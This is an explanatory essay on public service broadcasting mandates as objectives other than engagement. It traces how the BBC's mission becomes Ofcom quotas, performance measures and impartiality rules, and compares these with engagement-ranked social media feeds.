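# Public service broadcasting mandates as examples of objectives other than engagement

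## What a public service mandate is and why it is hard to measure

A public service mandate, or remit, is the set of duties that a law, charter or licence places on a broadcaster for the public's benefit. Typical duties are to inform, to educate, to treat political views fairly and to serve groups too small or too poor to interest advertisers. Some broadcasters with these duties are publicly funded, such as the BBC in Britain, and others are commercial stations that accept the duties as a condition of their licence. The British Academy's *Rethinking the Principles of Public Service Media for the Digital Society* (2022) quotes a narrower definition from the European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters: the public makes, pays for and controls the broadcasting for its own benefit, to inform, educate and entertain.

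### The Reithian formula

The three verbs were in use before John Reith, who usually gets the credit for them, applied to the BBC. Reith, an engineer, became its first general manager at the end of 1922 and made them its creed. In February of that year Herbert Hoover, then US Commerce Secretary, told a conference in Washington that radio should carry news, education and entertainment, along with commercial matters of wide importance. *Marconi Proposes* (Prosser, 2018) recounts that a British Post Office official transcribed the speech and that it shaped British policy that spring. In June David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America described broadcasting's job as "entertaining, informing, and educating the nation" and called it a public service, in a letter titled *National Broadcasting Envisaged* (Sarnoff, 1922). He put the emphasis on entertainment.

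According to Harris's *John Reith and the BBC 1922-1939*, Reith wanted entertainment to come after information and education. Critics complained that the BBC was giving people what it thought they needed. Reith replied in a 1924 book, excerpted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". Because the formula "inform, educate and entertain" doesn't assign weights to its three aims, it could describe either a service that followed public taste or one that set out to improve it.

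Information was also the last of the three to arrive in practice. Newspaper owners feared a competitor, and the BBC's first licence allowed it to broadcast only news bought from four named agencies. A ban on controversial subjects lasted until 1928. In the National Archives' *Letter to Lord Chancellor on the granting of a Royal Charter* (1926), the responsible minister asked for the BBC's first charter and praised broadcasting as a means of "education and entertainment", without mentioning information.

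### Charter, statute and licence

A mandate can be imposed by a charter, which in Britain the Crown grants under its own prerogative, by a statute, or by a licence with conditions, which a regulator or ministry issues. The BBC is subject to all three. The UK Government's *BBC Charter* sets out its mission, which still contains Reith's three verbs, and a list of public purposes. The Charter and the Communications Act 2003 make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for regulating the BBC (DCMS, 2016). Ofcom issues an operating licence with conditions meant to make the BBC fulfil the mission and promote the purposes. The current Charter expires on 31 December 2027. In October 2026, while the government was still working on its own proposals, a committee of MPs published recommendations for the next Charter in *BBC Royal Charter Review* (UK Parliament, 2026).

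### Engagement objectives

Commercial platforms usually pursue an engagement objective, which is easier to count than a public service mandate because it is defined by what users do, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. Social media companies pursue it with recommenders, software that selects and orders items for each user. In April 2023 the recommender at Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would reply, retweet or linger on the tweet for at least two minutes. A reasonable argument for this approach is that data on behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, and may reveal what people want better than their survey answers do. Economists call the wants inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and the wants that people report stated preferences.

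Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), tested whether engagement and user satisfaction agree. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set was the baseline because it reflects whom the user chose to follow. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions about the emotions in each tweet, its politics, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

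The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings in the baseline feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. Compared with the baseline, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile to a political side, whether the user's own or the opposing one (0.24 SD). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). Users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the baseline tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD).

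Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. It therefore succeeded by its own measure, made little overall difference by users' stated preferences, and failed on political material, which is closest to a broadcaster's duty to inform. The differences in stated preference are small, though, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

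Milli and colleagues also tried to remedy this by asking users what they wanted to see. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they built a feed of the ten that the user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore corrected one fault of the engagement objective and may have made another worse. The feed could only use those twenty or so tweets, so it could not include other civil tweets from opponents that the whole platform might have supplied.

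Later work makes the contrast between engagement and other objectives less clear. Ziv Epstein, co-author of a 2026 study of X's feed, told 404 Media (2026) that types of engagement differ, so it matters which ones a company chooses to predict. Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

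### From a value to a check

A mandate starts from a value, such as an educated public. That value can't be measured directly, so someone picks a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for it. Someone then sets a target for the proxy, and someone checks whether the broadcaster has reached it. The BBC Charter covers most of these steps in one clause, which requires the BBC's Board to set performance measures, with targets "where appropriate", to assess how well the BBC's services fulfil its mission.

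Some proxies track the value more closely than others. In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, the law requires a broadcaster to educate them about how the courts work.

| Kind of measure | What it counts | Result in the example | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, staff or working hours | £3 million spent | An expensive series can be dull or wrong |
| Output | What the broadcaster showed | 50 hours about the courts | Someone must decide whether a courtroom drama counts |
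| Exposure | What people saw | 900,000 adults watched at least an hour | The viewers may mostly be people who knew the subject already |
| Perception | What people say about it | 80% of viewers say they learned something | Viewers may confuse enjoyment with learning |
| Effect | What changed in people | Viewers answer 6.5 of 10 test questions correctly, other adults 5.5 | Better-informed people may have chosen to watch |

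Even the test scores in the last row do not measure how much the series taught. To measure that, the broadcaster could pay a random half of a panel of adults to watch, then test everyone. If the gap in scores shrank from 1 question to 0.3, most of the original difference would have come from who chose to watch.

Measures closer to a mandate's purpose, such as how much the public knows about the courts, cost more and take longer to produce results. They also depend on things outside the broadcaster's control, such as what schools teach. A regulator that wants a duty it can enforce next year has good reason to count hours of programming instead, even if it cares about public knowledge.

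### Goodhart's law

A measure also tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for raising it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A familiar cause is gaming, which means meeting the letter of a measure while failing its purpose. The broadcaster with a 50-hour target could make ten cheap hours about the courts and show each of them five times at three in the morning.

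The law can also apply even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose that each programme's score on some measure is its true educational value plus an unrelated error, and that value and error vary across programmes in the same way. Then, on average, half of a high-scoring programme's lead over the average programme is error. A manager who commissions only the top scorers will get less educational value than their scores suggest, and the gap grows as the manager selects more strictly on the score.

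In Twitter's ranking, a proxy differs from the value it stands for, but we cannot tell from one snapshot whether rewarding the proxy widened the gap. Milli and colleagues considered the possibility that people learn to write the kind of tweet the ranking favours. The baseline feed would then contain more of these tweets too, and the ranking's full effect would be larger than the one they measured.

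### Specification and verification

Specifying a broadcaster's duty means turning a value into a stated rule, target or metric. Verification then checks whether the broadcaster has met that rule, or has served the value behind it. Either step can fail on its own, and it matters who does the checking.

The first licence barely specified the BBC's objective. It required a service "to the satisfaction of the Postmaster General", which made him the judge without giving him a standard. Prosser describes Sir Evelyn Murray, the Post Office's senior official, as unwilling to be troubled with programming decisions. Twitter's engineers, by contrast, specified the objective of its ranking precisely enough for a computer to optimise, and the company could check at any time whether engagement had gone up. But it took a survey to find out whether users valued what they saw. In the invented case, the log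 of 50 broadcast hours verifies that the rule was followed, while the randomised test checks whether the broadcasts were valuable.

A broadcaster that checks itself knows its output better than an outside regulator does, but it also has a greater interest in a favourable result. In Britain, the BBC considers complaints about its programmes first, and complainants can then appeal to Ofcom.

### Pluralism and the problem of several values

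A duty to present a range of views must also specify whether the range should exist within one outlet, which is called internal pluralism, or across many, which is called external pluralism. A town with four partisan newspapers has external pluralism even if none of them prints an opposing view. As a monopoly, the early BBC could offer only internal pluralism. Harris relates that in 1928, as soon as the government lifted the ban on controversy, the BBC's Director of Talks, Hilda Matheson, arranged the first live radio debate between representatives of the three leading parties.

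Researchers measure internal pluralism by sampling one outlet's output and external pluralism by surveying the whole market. Both measures can be high even when a person hears only one side, because a resident of the four-newspaper town may read just one of the papers. The same problem can arise on a personalised service, where each user sees a different selection of content.

Pluralism also competes with other values. The feed built from users' stated preferences pleased them more but showed them less of the other side. In *Algorithms and Public Service Media*, Sørensen and Hutchinson (2018) write that a public broadcaster's recommender could help users manage their own media diet, win more exposure for the broadcaster's programmes, or promote enlightenment. They ask which of these comes first if it is to do all three.

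A broadcaster could combine the parts of its mandate into a single score by weighting them, for example 0.5 for information, 0.3 for education and 0.2 for entertainment. Five extra points of entertainment would then make up for losing two points of information, and a schedule with no news could score highest. Setting a minimum level for each part would rule that out. However, minimums don't help a broadcaster choose between schedules that meet them all, and one that is short of money may do no more than the minimum.

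Values can also be ranked by priority. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their feed that ranked tweets by stated preference and broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. Hostile content fell sharply, and users did not see more of their own side than in the ordinary feeds. The tie-break could have this effect because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which produced many ties. With finer ratings, the second value would have had much less influence.

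The remaining option is for people to weigh the values case by case. The BBC Charter relies on this kind of judgment. It requires the benefits of the BBC's decisions to outweigh their costs, with regard to economic, social and cultural effects, but it doesn't specify how much cultural benefit offsets a given economic cost.

### Judgement and accountability

If judgement is unavoidable, perhaps broadcasters should rely on it openly and drop the metrics. Editors can consider context that the designers of a coding scheme did not anticipate, and a measure fixed in advance will undervalue new kinds of programme. Reith wanted to give people "what one believes they should like and will come to like", but a survey taken before a broadcast cannot detect a taste that the broadcast creates. Under its Charter, the BBC should also take creative risks "even if not all succeed", and a manager judged on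 yearly targets has reason to avoid those risks.

Reith's contemporaries saw the weakness in this. The Labour politician Ellen Wilkinson reportedly remarked in 1931 that he had become "the Judge of What We Ought to Want". In a Commons debate of 1936, Clement Attlee, who had served on a committee reviewing the BBC, praised Reith's ability but said that Reith was impatient of criticism and liked to be surrounded by "yes" men. Reith may well have chosen better programmes than any formula would have, but the listeners who paid for the service had no way to check this and no agreed grounds for objecting if he chose badly. Editorial judgement is also not always purely professional. Sørensen (2019) contrasts the ideal of a consensus on what citizens should know with the conflicting interests and political expectations that have shaped public broadcasting in practice.

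The public can check some judgements without turning them into numbers. The BBC Charter protects the BBC's editorial independence, but it also requires the BBC to publish important decisions about changes to its creative remit and services, with its reasons and a summary of the evidence. Licence-fee payers can then dispute the reasons as well as the decision. This duty does not cover daily editorial choices, such as which story leads tonight's news, and a broadcaster fulfils or neglects a mandate to inform largely through those choices.

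## How the BBC's mission became quotas and performance measures

Ofcom sets the minimum amount of news that the BBC's main channels must carry, while the BBC's editors choose which story leads. Five layers of rules and reports connect that minimum to the BBC's mission to inform: the Charter, the BBC's agreement with the government, Ofcom's operating licence, the commitments the BBC publishes each year, and the measures Ofcom uses to judge the results.

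### From informed citizens to hours of news

The Charter breaks the mission into five public purposes: news, learning, creative and distinctive programmes, service to all the UK's communities, and reflecting the UK to the world. The news purpose calls for accurate and impartial coverage that lets people take part in democracy "as active and informed citizens".

The UK government's *BBC Framework Agreement* (2016), a deed between the Culture Secretary and the BBC, ranks below the Charter. It lists subjects that Ofcom's licence must cover, including the quantity and scheduling of news. Ofcom therefore had to set a required amount of news, but it could choose the amount.

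In Ofcom's *Operating licence for the BBC’s UK Public Services* (2023), the news purpose first becomes two objectives. News should be in-depth and high-quality, with stories from the local to the international, and audiences should find it easily. Then come conditions that Ofcom can enforce. The main ones for news, as of March 2024, were:

| Service | Minimum |
|---|---|
| BBC One | 1,520 hours of news a year, 280 of them in peak viewing time |
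| BBC One and BBC Two together | 450 hours of current affairs a year, 106 of them in peak viewing time |
| CBBC (children's television) | 35 hours of news a year |
| Radio 1 | 280 hours of news a year |
| Radio 2 | 867 hours of news and current affairs a year, 153 of them in peak listening time |
| Radio 4 | 2,750 hours of news and current affairs a year, including repeats |
| Radio 5 Live | 70% of output is news and current affairs |
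| iPlayer and Sounds (streaming) | No number, but the latest news programmes must be "easily discoverable" |

BBC One's minimum quota for news averages about four hours and ten minutes a day, including 46 minutes in peak time. The peak-time minimum stops the BBC from filling the whole quota when few people are watching, and overnight relays of the BBC News channel don't count towards the total. The quota does not measure depth or range, though the objectives include both, so a fifth report on one story counts as much as an equally long first report on another.

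If the BBC breaks a condition, Ofcom can order it to put things right or fine it up to £250,000. Households paid £3.8 billion in licence fees in 2022, according to *Modernising the BBC’s Operating Licence* (2023), Ofcom's statement accompanying the licence. The maximum fine equals about 35 minutes of that income, so an order is probably the more serious threat.

The licence sets no quota of hours for learning. The BBC must offer material that encourages people of all ages to learn informally, and must support children's formal learning online. Ofcom's definition of informal learning includes anything that encourages people to explore subjects such as art, science or nature, so an ordinary wildlife series would presumably qualify. ITV, a commercial rival, objected that the learning objectives didn't describe good provision clearly enough.

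The BBC's Board decides how to meet the conditions and what to promise beyond them. It must publish a plan before each financial year and report on it afterwards. Ofcom can question the plan but does not approve it.

The last layer is Ofcom's *Performance Measurement Framework* (2023), which has four measures. Availability covers what the BBC offers and what it spends. Consumption covers who uses it and for how long. Impact covers what audiences think of the output and how it affects them. Contextual factors cover evidence that fits none of these, such as industry opinions on whether the BBC took creative risks. Ofcom cannot enforce these measures as it can licence conditions, but it uses them to spot problems and may then add a condition to the licence.

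Impact is the measure closest to the aim of informing citizens. Until 2023 it meant only what audiences thought of the BBC. Ofcom's *Changes to our framework for assessing the BBC’s performance* (2023) widened it to include direct effects on audiences, but Ofcom expected to examine those effects in case studies rather than in its regular data. So each year Ofcom counts hours of news and asks people whether they trust it, but it doesn't regularly test whether they understand more.

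Ofcom also dropped a "minimum set of evidence" that it had committed in 2017 to collecting. Some respondents feared that the public would learn less about how Ofcom monitors the BBC. Radiocentre, the trade body for commercial radio, wanted the framework to keep naming the industry's standard audience figures. Ofcom replied that fixed lists go out of date and that it would publish all its data sources in an annex to each annual report. The annex lists the evidence Ofcom used but doesn't commit it to using the same evidence the next year, when the results may be worse.

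### Reach, quality, impact and value for money

Ofcom's measures resemble an earlier scheme the BBC devised for itself. In 2004, while preparing for the Charter that began in 2007, the BBC published a manifesto, *Building Public Value*, which proposed to judge services by reach, quality, impact and value for money. Reach is the share of the population that uses a service in a given period, usually a week. The BBC relied heavily on surveys to measure quality and impact, asking, for instance, whether people found a programme good or memorable. It often expressed value for money as the cost of each hour a person spent watching or listening.

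Reach differs from the engagement objectives of commercial platforms because heavy users can't inflate it. One person watching for ten hours adds as much viewing time as ten people watching for an hour each, but only a tenth of the reach. A broadcaster that everyone pays for has good reason to prefer reach. But the threshold for counting someone as reached can be very low. For television news, the BBC now sets it at three minutes in a week.

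Cost per viewer-hour favours popular programmes. An hour-long programme that costs £100,000 works out at 10p per viewer if a million people watch it and £2 if 50,000 do. A programme with the smaller audience could still be the better use of public money if nobody else would make it. The scheme left managers and the BBC Trust, which oversaw the BBC from 2007 to 2017, to decide how much quality or impact would justify the extra £1.90.

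The Trust also ran a public value test on proposed new services, weighing its own assessment of the benefit to the public against Ofcom's assessment of the effect on commercial competitors. It approved iPlayer in 2007, with restrictions such as a shorter period for keeping downloaded programmes. In 2009 it rejected a plan for local video news online, partly because it expected the plan to harm local commercial media.

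The current Charter abolished the Trust, and a public interest test replaced the public value test. The BBC now carries out the first assessment itself. Under the UK government's 2016 agreement, the BBC must conclude that a proposed change serves the mission, that it has taken reasonable steps to avoid unnecessary harm to competition, and that the public value justifies any remaining harm. Ofcom then reviews the case and can block the change. The agreement states that "direct comparison" of public value and harm to competition "may not be possible", so both the BBC and Ofcom must use judgement. The UK government amended the procedure in December 2025, and Ofcom (2026) brought in matching guidance on 16 June 2026.

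This test covers new services and changes that could seriously harm competition. A cut to a news programme would usually help the BBC's competitors, so it would not trigger the test. The licence is the main protection against such cuts.

### Fewer quotas and more reporting

Ofcom's first licence for the BBC, from 2017, consisted largely of minimum hours of programming on named channels. Ofcom based these minimums on what the BBC was then broadcasting, and set few requirements for the online services iPlayer and Sounds. By 2021, live television made up only 46% of the time people spent watching video, and the BBC wanted to move money from broadcasting to online services.

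The 2023 licence kept more than 70 quotas, over two thirds of the old number. Where Ofcom removed quotas, such as those for arts and religious programmes on Radio 2, it required a broad range of output and more reporting. The BBC must publish how many hours of such programmes it plans, and later report whether it delivered them. It must also announce and explain any "significant change" to its plans.

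The magazine publishers' trade body supported fewer quotas because it thought numerical targets push the BBC towards volume at the expense of quality. The BBC said fewer quotas would let it respond faster to changes in what audiences want. Others feared they would lead to a slow decline. Voice of the Listener & Viewer, a group that represents audiences, said the BBC would "mark its own homework", since it would now choose its own figures for the genres without quotas. The Welsh Government asked for a minimum in each genre.

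ITV suggested that a set amount of change in the BBC's content, such as 10%, should trigger a public review. If Ofcom compared only one year with the next, the BBC could cut a genre by 9% a year without triggering a review, and 38% of the genre would be gone after five years. Ofcom addressed this by defining a significant change as one that "could affect how the BBC meets the needs of audiences", including small cuts that add up over several years. It left the BBC to make the first assessment of whether a change is significant.

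Ofcom rejected the Welsh proposal because a minimum would take away the flexibility it wanted to give the BBC. It also denied that the BBC would be left to judge itself, since Ofcom would go on assessing performance and could quickly impose new quotas. But for these genres, the BBC now decides what it will be assessed against. It also no longer needs permission before making a cut, as it did under a quota. Under the reporting duty, it can announce the cut and proceed unless Ofcom steps in.

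The News Media Association, which represents publishers of newspapers and news websites, worried instead about competition. It called the licence a "missed opportunity" to limit the BBC's effect on commercial rivals and said it gave the BBC a "free pass" to expand.

Ofcom loosened some of the surviving quotas. It replaced daily and weekly quotas for radio news with annual ones after the BBC complained about the work of monitoring them. A station could have met an annual quota by broadcasting many hours of news during a war or an election and little in quiet weeks. To prevent this, Ofcom required news bulletins "regularly at frequent intervals throughout the day". This requirement is harder to game than an annual total, but it is also harder to enforce because Ofcom has to decide what counts as frequent.

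At the BBC's request, Ofcom also lowered the news quota on Radio 5 Live, a news and sport station, from 75% to 70%. The BBC wanted to broadcast more sport to attract younger men and people on lower incomes, whom it serves less well. Commercial radio companies pointed out that the change would raise the share of airtime available for sport from 25% to 30%, an increase of a fifth. They expected the BBC to fill it with football and boxing. Ofcom estimated that the change would add no more than eight hours of sport a week, and said it would monitor the range and volume of sports covered.

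The online duties are mostly about making programmes easy to find. On a television channel, a scheduler can place a documentary between two popular shows so that viewers come across it. On iPlayer people choose for themselves, so Ofcom required the BBC to make news, learning material and other important programmes "easily discoverable", but did not define the term. When Radiocentre and Voice of the Listener & Viewer asked how Ofcom would judge success, it answered that its method would evolve and that it expected the BBC to explain how it balances editors' choices with personalised ones.

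### Amendments since 2023

Ofcom's *Operating Framework for the BBC* (2024) lists four amendments to the new licence between January 2024 and December 2025, three of which reduced a quota for news or current affairs. In August 2024 Ofcom cut the peak-time news quota on the BBC Scotland channel from 250 hours a year to 125, and explained the decision in *BBC Scotland channel news provision*.

In July 2025 Ofcom lowered the BBC's quotas for news and current affairs on two radio stations. The quota fell from 1,043 hours to 710 on Radio Foyle, which serves the north-west of Northern Ireland, and from 1,224 to 675 on Asian Network, according to BizAsia's *Ofcom approves BBC Asian Network’s request to reduce news quota*. The BBC wanted to play more music on Asian Network to reach younger listeners. It had already reduced Radio Foyle's news hours. According to Ofcom's *Changes to BBC Radio Foyle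 and BBC Asian Network* (2025), the BBC announced in 2022 that it would replace a two-hour breakfast programme with a shorter one, and should have asked for a lower quota then, but it had miscalculated its output.

Radiocentre (2026) objected that such "retrospective approval" damages the credibility of the whole system because it suggests that the BBC treats licence conditions as flexible. The criticism fits Radio Foyle, where the quota neither prevented the cut nor brought it promptly to light, but it fits Asian Network less well, because there the BBC asked first. Even so, Ofcom originally based many quotas on what the BBC was already broadcasting, and it often lowers them when the BBC decides to broadcast less. The quotas are therefore weak evidence of how much news the public needs, though they do make the BBC apply publicly for changes, with reasons, and give opponents a chance to respond.

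The amendments of December 2025 followed a BBC plan to save £700 million by March 2028. Ofcom's *Changes to the BBC's Operating Licence* (2025) replaced the quota of 106 peak-time hours of current affairs on BBC One and BBC Two with one of 70 hours. Repeats could in principle have filled all 106 hours, but only new British programmes count towards the 70. If repeats had been filling more than 36 of the 106 hours, the lower quota requires the BBC to show more new programmes than before.

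Ofcom also approved the BBC's request to amend the condition on local radio. Under the new wording, programmes shared between stations can't count towards the quota for locally made programmes if they go out between 6am and 2pm on weekdays, the hours Ofcom considers most valuable to local listeners. Ofcom also removed Radio 5 Live's duty to publish how many hours of live commentary each sport received. The station must still cover at least 20 sports and list them, but nobody can tell from a list whether football takes up nearly all the hours, which the commercial stations had worried about in 2023.

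### What a score of 97% can show

The BBC made 254 commitments for 2024/25 in addition to its licence conditions. It met 97% of the commitments and all but one of the conditions, according to its own assessment in *Delivering our Mission and Public Purposes* (2025).

The BBC has to publish its plan before the year starts, so readers can compare its commitments with the results. A high score is some evidence that the BBC does what it announces. It is much weaker evidence that the BBC fulfils its mission, because the BBC wrote the commitments itself. If it had left out the seven or eight commitments it missed, it would have scored 100% for the same programmes.

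The percentage also gives every commitment the same weight, however vague. One commitment was that Radio 4's new schedule would "continue to prioritise news and current affairs output". The BBC concluded that it had met this commitment and described, among other things, a longer edition of *The Media Show* and several investigative series. It is hard to say what schedule would have failed to meet it.

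The licence quotas are firmer, and the BBC passed the main television ones easily. In 2024 BBC One carried 218 hours more news than the minimum, a margin of 14%. BBC One and BBC Two together carried 677 hours of current affairs against a quota of 450, although in peak time they carried only 15 hours more than the minimum of 106. Radio 5 Live gave 76% of its output to news, which would have met even the old 75% quota that the BBC had asked Ofcom to lower. The year may not be typical, because it included British and American elections. Still, most of these quotas seem to guard against steep cuts and have little influence on the schedule in an ordinary year.

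The BBC can also exceed a quota by a large margin for reasons that have little to do with its own efforts. BBC Parliament showed 2,461 hours from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, more than eight times its quota of 300 and 66% more than the year before. The BBC attributed the rise to the return of the Northern Ireland Assembly after a two-year suspension, and to the closure of the Westminster parliament for the election, which freed airtime.

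The report also includes survey results, most of them favourable. Among people who watch BBC television news every week, 79% said it sets a high standard for quality. That group excludes people who stopped watching because they disliked it. A comparison from Ofcom's survey is more useful, because the survey covered several broadcasters in the same way. Of those who had watched BBC channels in the past six months, 62% said the channels did well at helping them understand what is going on in the world, compared with 52% for ITV's channels and 50% for Channel 4's. However, viewers were rating their own understanding, and each broadcaster had a different set of viewers.

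The BBC reported that it had met every licence condition and commitment under the news purpose that year. According to The Media Leader's *The Brief*, Ofcom found in its annual report a few months later that 83% of adults used the BBC each week, but warned that the BBC must "take a firmer grip" on recent controversies about its news and current affairs. The BBC could meet its conditions and still receive this warning because the conditions mostly concern the number of hours broadcast, and the controversies were about the content.

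### Programmes made outside London

Under its fourth purpose, the BBC must portray the lives of people across the UK and invest in the creative economy of each nation. The licence sets quotas for the second duty. At least half of the British-made programmes for the UK-wide channels, measured by both hours and spending, must be made outside the M25, the motorway around London. At least 8% of the total must be made in Scotland, 5% in Wales and 3% in Northern Ireland, which is close to their shares of the UK population. The minimum for England outside the M25 is 30%, although roughly 70% of the UK population lives there.

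Several details of the quota make it harder to game. The BBC must meet requirements for both hours and spending. If the quota covered only hours, the BBC could make cheap daytime shows in Glasgow and expensive dramas in London, and if it covered only spending, a single costly drama might be enough. The BBC must also use a "suitable range" of production centres. Programmes made only for the BBC Scotland channel or the Gaelic channel BBC Alba don't count towards the quota, so the BBC can't use them in place of programmes for the whole country. If an expensive drama would use up the money for a nation, the BBC may ask Ofcom to reduce the hours for that year.

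Deciding where a programme was made is harder. Under Ofcom's criteria, a production qualifies as made outside London if it meets two of three tests: the producer has a substantive base outside the M25, at least 70% of the production budget is spent outside it, and at least half of the pay for off-screen staff goes to people who usually work outside it. Suppose a London company opens a substantive base in Glasgow and spends 40% of a programme's budget on off-screen staff. If 60% of that pay goes to people who usually work in London, their pay is 24% of the budget. The company can spend the other 76% in Scotland and qualify on its base and its spending, even though most of the staff pay went to Londoners.

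Critics in Scotland call one version of this "lift and shift", in which a broadcaster moves an established series north without changing much else. A well-known example is the quiz *The Weakest Link*, which the BBC moved from the London area to Glasgow in 2009. Critics complained that such moves brought staff up from London and did little for Scottish companies with ideas of their own. Broadcasters reply that a long-running series provides steady work that local crews can train on and studios can rely on, while a new drama may last for six episodes. The political debate programme *Question Time* is harder to classify, because it travels to a different town most weeks but the BBC credits it to Mentorn Scotland.

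After a review, Ofcom announced stricter guidance in 2019 for programmes broadcast from 2021. The guidance clarified what counts as a genuine base and required broadcasters to disclose which tests each programme had met. Critics can therefore check individual titles, but a production can still qualify by meeting two of the three tests.

Whether lift and shift counts as gaming the quota depends on which part of the fourth purpose the quota is meant to serve. Moving a quiz to Glasgow serves the economic part if crews there gain lasting work from it. The move doesn't improve the portrayal of Scottish life, which the production quota doesn't measure. For portrayal, the licence relies on audience surveys and a code of practice for commissioning programmes, which are looser tools than a percentage of hours.

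### The review of the Charter

The next BBC Charter must be in force by 1 January 2028, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The UK government opened its review of the Charter on 16 December 2025 with a consultation paper, *Britain's Story* (2025). The BBC replied in March 2026 with the 100-page *A BBC for All*. A headline in Seenit's *BBC Charter Review 2026* summarised the BBC's position as a call for a permanent charter and less regulatory oversight.

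In September, a House of Lords committee argued in UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) that any new duty for the BBC, such as promoting regional growth or media literacy, must come with enough money or an open admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere. Otherwise, the BBC would have to decide for itself which existing duties to neglect.

On 8 December 2026, the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised that the government would publish its White Paper, which will set out its preferred policies, before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026). Recent public debate has focused on how to replace or reform the licence fee. The government has not yet decided what the next Charter will require on performance measures, including how much of the BBC's performance Ofcom should judge and how much the BBC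 should judge itself.

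## How the BBC defines and audits impartiality

In 2025, Ofcom wanted the BBC to deal more firmly with controversies, most of which were about impartiality. Impartiality can't be measured in hours of programming. Ofcom checks it by ruling on complaints about particular programmes. The BBC has also paid outsiders to count who appears in its news and to read its coverage closely.

### What "due" means

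British broadcasters must show *due* impartiality. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which covers the BBC and commercial stations, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. What counts as due may depend on the subject, the type of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or include every argument.

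The word "due" lets an editor give a marginal view less time than a widely held one, or leave it out. It also lets the standard vary between programmes. A phone-in host may argue for lower taxes as long as callers who disagree get on air, but a newsreader may not. The *Broadcasting Act 1990*, an earlier law on commercial broadcasting, did not require broadcasters to show "absolute neutrality on every issue" or to stand apart from basic democratic principles. The BBC's guidelines contain almost the same words, so a BBC presenter need not be neutral about whether officials should count votes honestly.

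The period over which a broadcaster must achieve balance depends on the matter:

| Matter | Duty | Where the balance must appear |
|---|---|---|
| All news | Due accuracy and due impartiality | The code names no period |
| Political or industrial controversy, and current public policy | Due impartiality, with views given due weight | One programme, or a series taken as a whole |
| Major controversies and major policy matters | An "appropriately wide range of significant views" | Each programme, or clearly linked and timely programmes |
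| The BBC's own guidelines, as of 2014 | Breadth and diversity of opinion | The BBC's whole output, over "an appropriate period" |

Programmes form a series only if they are editorially linked, run on the same service, deal with related issues and address a similar audience, so an unrelated interview on Radio 4 can't make up for a one-sided film on BBC Two. The BBC also promises breadth across its whole output. Ofcom can't enforce that promise by examining one programme, so the BBC has to check it itself.

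None of these rules specifies how much weight each view should get. Two editors can agree on every fact about a small party and still disagree about whether its view on pensions is "significant". France's regulator counts how long politicians speak, but Britain leaves such questions to judgement. This spares broadcasters some absurd pairings of guests, but it also means that they and their critics can rarely prove whether coverage was impartial.

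### How a complaint reaches Ofcom

A viewer who thinks a BBC programme was biased must normally complain to the BBC first. If the first reply (stage 1a) is unsatisfactory, the viewer can ask the BBC to look again (stage 1b), and then take the complaint to its Executive Complaints Unit for a final decision (stage 2). The viewer can go to Ofcom only after that, and Ofcom investigates if it thinks the complaint raises a substantive issue under its code. Ofcom can intervene earlier if the BBC misses its own deadlines or in exceptional circumstances, such as when a programme seems likely to incite crime. It can also investigate without a complaint, and it can fine the BBC for serious or repeated breaches.

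Ofcom decides complaints itself rather than sending them back for the BBC to reconsider. It had told the BBC to issue a correction, clarification or amendment only twice since January 2020, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public. Ofcom received 1,785 complaints about the BBC's due impartiality in 2023/24, up from 918, according to the blog David Lloyd Radio, which quotes Ofcom's annual report for that year. Ofcom found that none warranted an investigation. These figures could mean that the BBC almost never breaks the rule, or that the rule is so flexible that a breach is hard to establish.

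The totals also don't show whether complainants think the BBC leans left or right, because Ofcom does not log the direction of the alleged bias. It has declined to search its records case by case because of the cost.

Outsiders can now check more of this process than before. In 2022 Ofcom began requiring the BBC to publish its reasons when it rejects a complaint about impartiality or accuracy at the final stage, as City AM's *BBC must improve complaints handling warns media watchdog Ofcom* reported. In December 2025 the government gave Ofcom a new duty to review a representative sample of the BBC's final decisions that complainants had not taken to Ofcom. Appeals come from unusually persistent people, so a representative sample should give a fairer picture of how the BBC treats complaints, though it will still leave out everyone who gave up after the first or second reply.

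Ofcom also now has a code for BBC websites, apps and social media accounts, called the BBC Online Material Code. In December 2025 it was still logging complaints about this material under the BBC's own guidelines, but by November 2026 it was assessing them under the new code. In its consultation on the code, Ofcom proposed to keep the due impartiality rules and replace "a programme" with "an online item".

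All these procedures work best when a particular item is at fault. A complaint can show that an interview was unfair, but it can't easily show that the BBC neglects a subject, because no single programme is responsible for the neglect.

### From the seesaw to the wagon wheel

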